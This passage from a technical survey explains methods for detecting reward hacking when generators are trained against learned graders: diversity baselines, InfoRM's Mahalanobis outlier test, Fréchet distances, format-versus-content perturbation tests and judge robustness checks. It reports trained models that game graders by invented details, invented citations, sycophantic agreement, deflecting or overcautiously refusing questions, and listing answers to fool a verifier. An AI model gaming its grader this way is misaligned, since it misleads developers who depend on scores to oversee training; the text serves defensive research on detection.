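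A diversity score means little without a baseline. In the study by Koddenbrock and colleagues, real microscope pictures had an average similarity of 0.88, which might otherwise be mistaken for a collapse. The last checkpoint of their main run reached 0.93, and a model trained on only 50 images reached 0.97. For text, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some fine-tuned models are more diverse than the human-written data they are meant to match, so a baseline is also needed to tell whether outputs are too similar or too varied.

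The easiest baseline is the generator just before optimisation. Using it excludes the effect of earlier imitation training, but cannot separate gaming from the narrowing that reinforcement learning causes even without gaming. A better comparison is a second run in which the developer trains the same generator on the same prompts with a grader that is much harder to game, such as an answer key or a stronger model, and measures diversity at the same steps. If diversity halves in both runs, the fall is weak evidence of gaming. If it halves only under the weaker grader, the developer should read those outputs closely. Both runs need the same sampling temperature, the same number of answers per prompt and, as far as possible, answers of equal length, because all three affect the measures. Khoriaty and colleagues cut every set of responses to a common length for this reason, and had to discard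 111 of their 300 prompts because the shortest answers left too little text to compare.

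## Looking for outliers in embedding space

Diversity scores compare a generator's outputs with one another, but embeddings can also show how far the outputs have moved during optimisation. Before optimisation begins, the developer embeds the generator's answers to a fixed set of prompts, which gives a cloud of points. At each later checkpoint, the developer embeds the generator's new answers to the same prompts and counts how many fall outside the cloud.

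A learned grader is most reliable on outputs like those in its training data, which often come from the generator before it was optimised. The grader has had little chance to learn how to score outputs whose embeddings lie far from those of its training data. If such outputs become common while the proxy score rises, the model may be gaming the grader.

How well outlier detection works depends on the embedding and the distance measure. The most developed version uses an embedding from inside a reward model built for the purpose.

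### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model calculates its score directly from the thousands of numbers in a language model's last layer. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model that first compresses this layer into a much shorter vector and calculates the score from that alone. In a later version, the shorter vector has 128 or 256 numbers.

For each number in the short vector, InfoRM produces a mean m and a standard deviation s, then draws the value from that normal distribution. Training improves the model's predictions of people's choices, but subtracts a cost for every number:

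cost = ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This penalty is the KL divergence between the number's distribution and a standard normal one. If m is 0 and s is 1 for every response, the number is pure noise and the penalty is 0. If m is 2 and s is 0.1, the number carries precise information about the response and the penalty is 3.8. A weight β scales the penalty, and 0.1 worked best. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. The general technique is called an *information bottleneck*.

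The bottleneck removes features that don't help to predict the labels. It is meant to filter out features unrelated to human preferences, such as length, but if people in the training data chose longer responses more often, length does help, and the bottleneck may keep it. Even so, generators trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained against an ordinary reward model, so InfoRM seems to remove some of the length bias.

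### From clusters to a significance test

The 2024 paper measured drift with a *Cluster Separation Index*. An algorithm groups the later responses into clusters in the compressed space. The researchers multiply the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest earlier response by the number of responses in the cluster, then add up the results. If 80 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest earlier response, and 20 form another whose centre is 5 away, the index is 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 5 = 116.

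In a run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when a group of outliers appeared, and stayed high. But the index has no natural scale, so there is no obvious level at which to raise an alarm. Doubling the number of responses would bring it to 232 even if the generator didn't change.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP), which is a share of responses. The calculation has five steps:

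1. Pass the earlier and later responses through InfoRM to get a vector for each.
2. From the earlier vectors, calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each number varies and which numbers vary together.
3. For each later vector v, calculate the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ). This measures distance in units of the earlier responses' own spread.
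4. Convert d² to a p-value, the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least this far out. If the earlier vectors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has numbers.
5. Report the share of later responses with p below 0.01.

If the generator hasn't changed, this share should be about 1%.

### Why the nearer point can be the outlier

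Suppose each vector has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated, average zero and have variances of 1 and 0.04. In two dimensions, the cutoff for p = 0.01 is a squared distance of 9.21.

| Later response | Ordinary distance from the centre | Squared Mahalanobis distance | p | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.0) | 1.12 | 0.5²/1 + 1.0²/0.04 = 25.25 | 0.000003 | yes |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.50 | 2.5²/1 + 0 = 6.25 | 0.044 | no |

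The first response is less than half as far away in ordinary distance, but it lies five standard deviations out along a direction where the earlier responses hardly varied. Suppose the first number measures how detailed a response is, which naturally differs between questions, and the second measures how much it apologises, which used to be nearly constant. A moderate increase in apologies is then much more unusual than a large increase in detail.

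With 128 dimensions, the test becomes less sensitive to any single exploit. An ordinary response has an average squared distance of 128, and the cutoff is about 168. If an exploit moves every response by three standard deviations along one direction, the average rises only to 137, and about 4% of responses exceed the cutoff. A test along that one direction would flag about two-thirds of the responses, but the developer would have to know the direction in advance.

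### Results on four language models

Miao and colleagues tested the measure on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all small by current standards. They trained each with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, then collected responses to prompts from fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labelled each response as gamed or normal.

For all four models and all fifteen datasets, the responses labelled as gamed lay well outside the earlier cloud, while the normal ones stayed close to it. When the training grader was an ordinary reward model, MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply. In the same runs, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those from before reinforcement learning, and their win rate fell markedly late in training.

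The researchers also used MOP to decide when to stop training. On the two datasets they report, stopping early produced a better model than either finishing the run or adding a KL penalty. This result is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone labelling individual responses as gamed.

In a comparison on one model and one dataset, only the Mahalanobis distance separated gamed responses from normal ones. The ordinary distances of the two groups overlapped heavily, and the cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all responses.

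In the runs against an ordinary reward model, InfoRM acted somewhat like a reference grader, although it was trained on the same data as that model. The results are harder to interpret when InfoRM was itself the training grader. In those runs, MOP stayed low on every dataset, which Miao and colleagues interpret as successful prevention of gaming. But late in training, the win rate on harmlessness prompts still declined somewhat. There may have been only a little gaming, and so only a few outliers. Or a generator trained against InfoRM may learn exploits that don't appear as outliers in InfoRM's own embedding space.

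### What the labels cover

GPT-4 worked from a list of three patterns, marking a response as gamed if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. The experiments therefore show that these three faults appear as outliers in InfoRM's space, but they don't show that a confident false statement would, or an answer that omits the dose and gets credit for it anyway.

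This is a serious limitation, because a developer could find severe repetition by reading a few dozen responses, and a detector is most useful for exploits that nobody has thought to list.

The labels seem accurate for the patterns they cover. In an earlier paper from the same group, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), two experts checked GPT-4's labels on dialogue and agreed with 97.5%. However, the experts used the same descriptions of gaming as GPT-4, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 applied the descriptions properly, but not whether the descriptions miss other kinds of gaming. For summaries, the group found gaming too hard to describe to GPT-4 and took the labels from InfoRM instead. The experts agreed with 95% of those, which is reassuring about InfoRM, but the labels can't be used to test InfoRM because it produced them.

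GPT-4 produced both the labels and the falling win rates, so they are not independent evidence. If GPT-4 misses an exploit when labeling responses, it will probably also miss it when comparing them. The evidence that gamed responses separate from normal ones consists of plots, with no count of how many gamed responses the 0.01 cutoff catches or how many normal ones it flags.

### Setting the cutoff

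Before the test, Miao and colleagues pass the vectors through a further mapping that preserves local differences and makes gamed responses stand out more. The clean separation therefore isn't due to the bottleneck alone. They also discard earlier responses that lie far from the centre, because the rest then look more like a normal distribution.

Discarding extreme responses makes the cloud look smaller than it is. In two dimensions, keeping only the innermost 90% of a normally distributed cloud shrinks the estimated variances to about 74% of their true values. The test then flags about 3% of ordinary responses instead of the intended 1%. Miao and colleagues don't say how much they filter out, so the effect on their figures could be larger or smaller.

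Too small a sample causes a bigger problem. A covariance matrix for 128 numbers has 8,256 distinct entries. If the developer estimates them from 500 earlier responses, ordinary new responses have an average squared distance of about 173 instead of 128. That is above the cutoff of 168, so the test would flag more than half of the responses from a generator that hadn't changed. With 5,000 earlier responses, the average is about 131.

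A developer can set the cutoff without relying on the chi-squared distribution by holding back some of the earlier responses, running them through the same steps, and choosing the value that flags 1% of them. This also corrects for the filter and the extra mapping, and it works with any embedding.

### Features from an ordinary reward model

Miao and colleagues say the method works only in InfoRM's compressed space. In an ordinary reward model's space, outliers were more scattered, and many were not gamed responses. But they based this comparison on two-dimensional maps of the responses, and other researchers have got useful signals from ordinary reward models.

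*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures novelty by prediction error instead of distance. A small network learns to predict an ordinary reward model's internal features on typical responses. It predicts them well only for familiar kinds of response, so a large error marks an outlier. The method, designed for best-of-n, needs only prompts, not human labels, and was fairly robust to the choice of prompts. The survey by Wang and colleagues also describes Adversarial Reward Auditing, which trains an auditor network on a reward model's second-to-last layer.

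The clearest figures come from *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 1.3-billion-parameter text-to-video model against a fixed reward model. The reward model takes the generator's unfinished, still noisy videos as input, which saves computation but also makes it quick to exploit. *CORE* compared the reward model's features for generated and real videos. The spread in the table is the distance between a generated video and its ten nearest generated neighbours, divided by the same figure for real videos.

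| Training step | Reward | Amount of motion | Image quality | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 0.74 |

As the reward rose, the generated videos became nearly still, lost some quality, and bunched together in the reward model's feature space. Almost all of the bunching happened by step 500, before most of the motion disappeared, which would make it a good early warning. But the paper also gives a second set of scores for a fixed-reward run at step 500, with motion at 67.1 and image quality at 60.0, so the order of events is uncertain.

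Real and generated videos also separated almost perfectly, with only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. This is weaker evidence of gaming than it seems, because the generated videos were compared with real ones and not with the generator's own earlier ones. An untrained generator's videos may be just as easy to tell from real ones, and the reward model already scored them higher than real ones before training began (0.666 against 0.551). The fall in spread is more informative because it happened during the run.

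Bunching also shows that gamed outputs don't have to move outwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case where an outlier check would have been misleading. It compares language models trained on preference data with different strengths of penalty for moving away from their starting point. The stronger the penalty, the closer the responses were to the centre of the reward model's training data, but the less certain an ensemble of reward models was about their scores. The paper attributes this to the responses' low diversity. It used cosine distance, which also failed in the comparison by Miao and colleagues, so Mahalanobis distance might have given a different result.

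### An embedding from outside the grader

All of these embeddings come from graders, which is an advantage because a reward model calculates its score from its features. An exploit therefore cannot raise the score without changing those features, but it might not change an embedding from another model.

The disadvantage, as with diversity measures, is that a grader's features share the grader's blind spots, which an embedding from an unrelated model may avoid. (The generator's own hidden states are another option. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that they differ between gamed and normal responses.)

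*Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026) tests whether embeddings from a separate model can reveal an LLM judge's mistakes. Two language models rated the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences on a six-level scale for language learners. Ehara then embedded the sentences with ModernBERT, a text encoder with about 395 million parameters.

The method finds the average embedding for each of the two levels that the judge assigned most often, then takes the direction from the easier average to the harder one. Sentences rated harder should lie further along this direction. The ratings that fit this order worst are the most suspicious.

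The table compares this method with using the judge's confidence in its rating. Each figure is the probability that a rating the human disagreed with looks more suspicious than one the human agreed with, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | Human rater | ModernBERT | Judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | A | 0.606 | 0.561 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | B | 0.547 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-235B | A | 0.593 | 0.567 |
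| Qwen3-235B | B | 0.537 | 0.539 |

ModernBERT did better for rater A and slightly worse for rater B. It did better in all four cases when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Still, none of these figures is much better than guessing, and they may slightly overstate ModernBERT's performance because it was one of the best of the eleven embedding models Ehara tried.

The experiment concerns a judge's errors on ordinary sentences, with no generator trying to score well. Still, the idea of checking scores against positions in embedding space seems worth borrowing. A response that gets a high score but sits among low-scoring ones in an unrelated embedding should be checked again, even if it isn't an outlier. But the embedding has to reflect the quality being scored. Ehara warns that a general text embedding may capture the difficulty of a sentence but not that of a physics problem,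 which depends on the concepts and steps involved.

### Comparing whole clouds

MOP tests one response at a time, so it can miss a small change that affects all of them. A *Fréchet distance* compares the two clouds as wholes. It treats each as a normal distribution and compares their means and covariances:

squared distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Suppose the earlier outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and training moves these to 0.5 and 0.6. The squared distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, but the share of outliers falls from 1% to about 0.03% because the new outputs are bunched well inside the range of the earlier ones. A Fréchet distance would therefore pick up the kind of bunching seen in the video experiment, which an outlier count might miss.

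Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this formula doesn't adjust for how much the earlier outputs varied in each direction. In the two-dimensional example, moving every output by 0.6 in either direction adds 0.36, although the move is three standard deviations in one direction and only 0.6 standard deviations in the other.

Chemists use a version introduced in *Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (Preuer, Renz and colleagues, 2018). Its embedding comes from a network trained to predict the results of about 6,000 laboratory assays. Preuer and colleagues first measured the distance between 200,000 real molecules and smaller samples of other real molecules. The distance should be near zero, but it was 31.9 for a sample of 50 molecules, 4.4 for 500 and 0.42 for 5,000.

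They then scored several generators. One that imitated known molecules had a distance of 1.6, while those optimised to produce molecules active on a dopamine receptor had distances of 24 to 48. Two of the methods were scored at two points in training, and the distance grew for both. This should happen whether or not the generators were gaming their property predictors, because they were optimised to produce an unusual kind of molecule. A sample of 50 ordinary molecules would have had about as large a distance. Preuer and colleagues suggest using a different comparison set for targeted generators. Known active molecules would be a natural choice, because a successful generator should move towards them.

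The embedding network can also mislead. The usual Fréchet distance for images uses Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the object classes of ImageNet, a dataset with no class for people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues found that on portraits this distance depends mostly on things outside the face, such as seat belts and bow ties.

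They then generated images and kept a subset in which Inception-V3 recognised each class as often as it did in real photographs. This didn't improve any of the images themselves. The table shows how much the Fréchet distance to the real photographs fell when measured with each of four networks.

| Images | Inception-V3 (ImageNet classes) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet classes) | SwAV (no class labels) | CLIP (captions) |
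|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 11.3% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Cats | 10.7% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Places | 9.3% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

ResNet-50 appears to confirm the improvement because it was trained on the same classes as Inception-V3. SwAV and CLIP were trained differently, and the distances measured with them barely change. Graders that share errors create the same problem. A developer who checks one embedding with another should pick a network trained for a different task, since a different architecture did little to help here.

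The effect also occurs without deliberate selection. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe an image generator that used an ImageNet-trained network during its training. Its Fréchet distance was comparable to that of a generator whose images people rated higher.

### Honest outliers and ordinary exploits

Outlier checks measure novelty, and gaming is only one cause of it. If a medical model rarely stated doses before training and learns to state them every time, its answers may become outliers because they have improved.

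This is close to unavoidable with a grader's own features. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, as in many reward models, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that an output scoring k standard deviations above the earlier average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of at least k², whatever made it score well. With 128 features, the average output passes the cutoff once training has raised the score by about 6.3 of its original standard deviations, even if all of the gain is real. InfoRM uses a small network instead of a weighted sum, so the bound doesn't hold exactly, but a large rise in score probably has a similar effect.

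In the best-of-16 example, the winner was 1.77 standard deviations above average no matter how biased the grader was, so the bound on its squared distance is 3.1 for every grader.

There is still a theoretical reason to care about distance. Miao and colleagues show that, for a score of this kind, many different sets of weights fit the human preference data about equally well. These weights give similar scores to outputs near the centre of the cloud, but the largest possible difference between their scores grows in proportion to the Mahalanobis distance. So a large distance means that the score could be badly wrong, but isn't evidence that it is. The same argument supports using the distance as a penalty during training.

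The opposite failure occurs when an exploit was already common before training. Suppose a share p of the earlier outputs contained some feature, and the embedding records it as a single number, 1 if present and 0 if absent, that is uncorrelated with its other numbers. The feature then adds (1 − p)/p to the squared distance of any output that has it.

| Share of earlier outputs with the feature | Contribution to squared distance | Average total with 128 dimensions | Above the cutoff of 168? |
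|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 136 | no |
| 1% | 99 | 226 | yes |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,126 | yes |

Training could raise the feature's share from 10% to 100% and still leave most outputs inside the cloud. The average output with the feature crosses the cutoff only if fewer than about 1 in 42 earlier outputs had it. This matters because graders often make many mistakes before training starts, as the weak grader did in the science experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. A Fréchet distance would detect the shift in share because the feature's mean value changes, but a diversity score or a simple count would detect it too.

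Counting outliers works especially poorly for best-of-n, because every winner comes from the unchanged generator. If 1% of the generator's outputs are outliers, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Even if the grader always scored the strangest output highest, only about 15% of winners would be flagged.

Outlier checks are therefore probably more useful for choosing which outputs to examine than for deciding whether a run has gone wrong. A developer can have a reference grader or people review a sample of the flagged outputs to find out whether the new behaviour is an exploit or an improvement. The review should also include some unflagged outputs, because the check will not flag an exploit that was common from the start.

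## Changing form and content separately

Diversity measures and outlier checks can show that a generator's outputs have changed, but not whether that change caused the higher score. A developer can check this with a *perturbation test*, which means editing the outputs and scoring them again. One edit changes a response's form, such as its layout, without changing the content, and another damages the content but keeps the form. If the score reflects quality, it should stay about the same after the first edit and fall after the second.

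In an invented example, someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and the grader gives two responses 8 out of 10 each. Response A clearly explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs. Response B only hints at this, but uses three headers and a lot of bold text.

| Version | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 8.0 |
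| Same content in plain paragraphs | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Same layout, advice reversed | 3.0 | 7.5 |

Response A's score drops 0.2 points without its layout and 5.0 points without its advice. Response B's score drops 2.5 points without its layout and 0.5 points without its advice, so it depends mostly on layout.

A score that stays the same after both edits is also suspicious, because it must come from something that neither edit changed. If both responses opened with "As a leading expert" and the rewrites kept that phrase, the test would not show how much the phrase affected the score.

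### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, automated a version of this. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five format variants of each response by turning paragraphs into bullet points, removing headers or changing other markup, while keeping the length within 5%. It also makes five content variants, which paraphrase the response or extract its key information but keep the layout. The loss from each kind of edit is the original score minus the average score of the five variants. The gaming signal is

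G = format loss / (format loss + content loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags a response if G is above 0.6, a threshold that Akter and colleagues chose to fit human labels. In the ibuprofen example, G is 0.2/5.2 = 0.04 for response A and 2.5/3.0 = 0.83 for response B.

An edit that accidentally changes the meaning would spoil the comparison, so every variant must pass an audit. The variant's sentence embedding must have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the original's, and a second model must give a probability above 0.7 that each version implies the other. Summaries must also keep more than 80% of the key names. About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants passed. In samples of 100 edits of each kind, people judged that about 87% kept the meaning.

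The audits matter a lot, because the false positive rate was 18.3% when edits failed them and 6.2% when they passed. In 23 other cases, an edit passed the audits but human raters saw a change of meaning, and G's correlation with the human labels was only 0.31 in those cases.

The content variants have to pass the same audit, so they are faithful paraphrases that don't damage the response. This departs from the logic of the ibuprofen example. A sound grader should give a faithful paraphrase the same score as the original, so the content loss is about zero. G is then close to 1 even if reformatting lowers the score by only 0.02 points, and the test flags a good response.

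The formula also fails when a paraphrase scores higher than the original. Akter and colleagues describe a gamed response with a format loss of 0.31 and a content loss of −0.12. That gives a G of 0.31/0.19, or 1.63, although G is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. A developer building such a test should use a content change that actually damages the content, and should look at the two losses separately as well as at G.

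### What the reported accuracy refers to

The paper's main result for reinforcement learning is 78.4% precision (the share of flagged episodes that involved gaming) and 81.7% recall (the share of gamed episodes that were flagged), measured on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments. These figures come from six anomaly detectors rather than a perturbation test. The detectors look for things like sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions. Two of them compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which a developer using a learned grader usually can't observe.

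*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures for the same six detectors, and it contains no perturbation test. The 2026 paper explains how one could perturb a reinforcement learning environment, for example by slightly changing a simulator's physics, but it gives no accuracy figures for this.

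The language-model results do involve perturbations. Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on four tasks against two judges, and people labelled 1,200 instances. The headline figures of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall are identical to those for summaries judged by GPT-4. In the comparison of components, the full system has 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. In both cases, precision would be lower in runs where gaming is rarer than the 17% found here.

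That system combines the perturbation test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other looks for right answers reached by invalid reasoning. Removing the perturbation test lowered F1 (which combines precision and recall) from 0.734 to 0.694, so the test helps, but the other two detectors do fairly well without it. With three kinds of edit not used in tuning, such as reordering sentences or making the tone more casual, F1 was 0.709.

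The most useful result is about exploits that don't depend on format. Akter and colleagues built three sets of 150 responses that use such exploits and measured how many each detector caught.

| Kind of gaming | Caught by perturbation test | Caught by correlation tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Agreeing with whatever the user says | 11.7% | 67.1% |
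| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

The correlation tracker catches most of what the perturbation test misses, but it needs human scores throughout training. A developer who has enough human scores to use it has already solved much of the problem.

### Testing the grader alone

A developer can run perturbation tests on a grader before training anything against it. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took responses from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general questions that also uses rubrics. They damaged a growing share of each response by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random or adding irrelevant ones.

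Reversing sentences lowered the graders' scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Padding had much less effect. Irrelevant additions often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by even 25%.

Padding a response leaves in place every fact that earns credit, so rubrics that mostly reward including facts, like those Mahmoud and colleagues studied, provide little basis for deducting points. This weakness is worrying in a grader used for training, because training often makes responses longer.

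In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released a tool that generates both kinds of edit. They used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on three benchmarks of written responses. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected verdict.

| Edit | Expected verdict | Dangerous misuse (FORTRESS) | Harmful content (HarmBench) | Student essays (PERSUADE) |
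|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated grading) | unchanged | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Spacing or indentation | unchanged | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | unchanged | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | unchanged | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | reversed | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than changes in wording. Reading the essay column as support for this is risky, because the first row shows that the judges gave the expected score only 38% of the time on unedited essays, no better than with altered spacing. Essays are scored from 1 to 6, which leaves more room for random variation than a yes-or-no verdict. Any perturbation test with a language-model judge needs a baseline on unedited text, or the developer will mistake random variation for sensitivity to the edits.

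The last row is more troubling because the judges missed half of the reversals on FORTRESS. However, the tests used only about ten responses per benchmark, so a single judge's pass rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 points.

The tool also edits transcripts of AI agents at work. Three judges caught 14 of 16 planted violations, while Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11. People had to correct 14 of the 16 damaged transcripts first, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. Automated damage may not work, especially on sensitive topics.

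*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a variant that reverses the rubric criterion and leaves the response unchanged. If a response passes "recommends a scan", it should fail "does not recommend a scan". On HealthBench conversations, the judge correctly reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of responses from a Gemma model and 32.2% from a Llama model. A judge that gives the same verdict on opposite criteria is not grading the criterion, so a generator's response could pass without meeting it.

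### Comparing sensitivity before and after training

A grader can give undeservedly high scores to text with headers even if a particular generator has never learned to use them. To show that the generator exploits this weakness, a developer has to compare its outputs from before and after optimisation.

The developer collects answers to the same prompts from the starting generator and the trained one, removes the suspected feature from both sets, and scores all the versions with the training grader. For each generator,

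average score = average score after the edit + average loss from the edit

so the rise in score over training splits exactly into two parts. Here are some invented numbers.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 6.0 | 8.0 | +2.0 |
| Headers and lists removed | 5.8 | 6.3 | +0.5 |
| Loss from the edit | 0.2 | 1.7 | +1.5 |

Removing the headers and lists eliminates three-quarters of the improvement. The 1.7 drop in the trained model's scores would not have shown this by itself, because the starting generator's scores might have dropped just as much. The remaining 0.5 of the improvement could be better content or another exploit that the edit left in place.

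The developer can compare the effect of damaging the content in the same way. If reversing the advice lowered the score by 3 points before training but by only 1 point afterwards, the score now depends less on what the response advises.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tracked such a gap through training, although their verifier was a program and not a learned grader. The task was to find a logical rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains, and the verifier accepted the list. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because a real rule still works after renaming but a list of the old names doesn't.

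They then trained two copies of one model. In the copy rewarded by the original verifier, a gap between the ordinary and renamed scores opened midway through training and kept widening, which shows roughly when the gaming began. In the copy whose reward required answers to survive renaming, the gap stayed near zero. Renaming is mechanical and cannot change the logic of the task, so this test needs no rewriting model and no audit, but few questions about the quality of prose can be tested this cleanly.

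### Features that work together

Removing one feature at a time can badly underestimate an exploit. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a feature's *price* as the average drop in score when it is deleted. They used fixed rules to delete features from 18,537 trained responses, leaving every other character unchanged.

| What they deleted | Drop in score (standard deviations) |
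|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 0.174 |
| List markers | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.485 |

Removing the headers and lists together causes a drop 2.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each alone. When only one is removed, the grader still gives the response much of the credit for being well formatted. So a developer should also remove all the suspected features together.

The same experiment tested whether a feature's effect on the reward model's score predicts what a generator will learn. The researchers retrained the reward model to change the effects of chosen features, then continued training generators against it. The changes in effect correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes in behaviour for which the forecast was consistent. But they explained only 50% of the size of the changes in headers, lists and length, and 7% for length alone. The set-up can't measure the effect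 of length separately, because nobody can shorten a response while leaving everything else in it unchanged.

A different forecast, based on the covariance between each feature and the change in reward across several responses to the same prompt, explained 82%. Perturbing a grader therefore gives a decent idea of what a generator may learn, but a poor idea of how much longer its responses will get. This is another reason to compare the trained generator's outputs with its earlier ones.

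### What the editor and the auditor must not share

The model that rewrites the responses can bias the result. If it comes from the same family as the grader, the grader may favour its style and score the rewritten responses too high, which hides some of the drop in score from removing an exploit. A developer can estimate the effect by asking for a light rewording that keeps the headers, then comparing the full rewrite with that version instead of the original. Where possible, removing the exploit with fixed rules avoids the problem.

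The auditor can also misjudge whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that swapping words for synonyms hurt a grader's reliability more than typos or paraphrases did, but some of the swaps had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so a lower score was correct in those cases. Simple mechanical checks help because they don't share a language model's blind spots. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, requires rewrites of mathematics and code to keep every number, and applies no penalty to a response if none of its rewrites passes the checks.

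Shared factual errors are harder to deal with. Suppose a trained generator produces a confident claim that a herb cures infections, and the grader, the rewriting model and the auditor all treat it as true. The form edit keeps the claim, so the score stays high. The content edit reverses the claim, which makes the response true, and the score falls. The original response passes both halves of the test because the grader is wrong. This may be why the Evaluator Stress Test detected so few confident false statements, although its content edits were only paraphrases. The methods for measuring shared errors between graders also apply to these models.

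### Guessing what to change

The tester also has to guess which feature matters. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained generators against two reward models, neither of which verified facts. One overrated confident specifics, and in 97–100% of test questions its generators learned to invent details about things that don't exist. The other overrated displays of diligence, and its generators learned to deflect 67–98% of factual questions. Removing headers would not have revealed either exploit.

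One option is to try many edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench, a benchmark with 28 transformations meant to preserve meaning, including translating text into Spanish and back. But trying more edits brings more false alarms. If each of 28 edits had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a healthy run, the chance of at least one would be 76%. It's probably better to choose edits based on what the other checks find. If a count of opening words shows that most responses now begin with "Certainly", or an outlier check finds a cluster of unusually apologetic responses, the developer can edit out that feature.

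### When form is part of quality

A grader is sometimes right to reward form. Numbered steps make a repair guide easier to follow, and in Python, indentation affects what the code does. The PERSUADE benchmark grades the quality of student writing, so a paraphrase can deserve a different score even if it makes the same argument. Akter and colleagues found gaming harder to detect in instruction following than in summaries, and suggest this is because a model that adds useful headers may really be improving.

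A fall in score after a form edit is therefore evidence of gaming only if it is larger than the real loss of quality. A developer can estimate the real loss by having people rate the original and edited responses on the grader's scale. In the before-and-after example, removing headers and lists lowered the score of the trained model's responses by 1.7 points. If people's ratings of the same responses fall by 0.6, the grader overrates the formatting by about 1.1 points. If their ratings also fall by 1.7, the grader does not overrate the formatting.

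These ratings have to come from people who check the content, since hurried raters may prefer headers for the same reason the grader scores them higher. If the user asked for a bulleted list, the bullets are part of the content, so the developer should leave that prompt out of the form test.

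## Signals from the generator itself

Developers can also look for gaming in the generator itself, without a second grader or edited outputs. They can examine the probability it assigns to each word it writes, the reasoning it often produces before answering, and its internal activity, which can differ between honest and gamed outputs.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a signal that takes less compute than their panel, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how much a generator's answers change when it is given the rubric. During training, only the grader is given the rubric. If training teaches the generator to meet the criteria, the answers it writes without the rubric should come to resemble those it writes with it.

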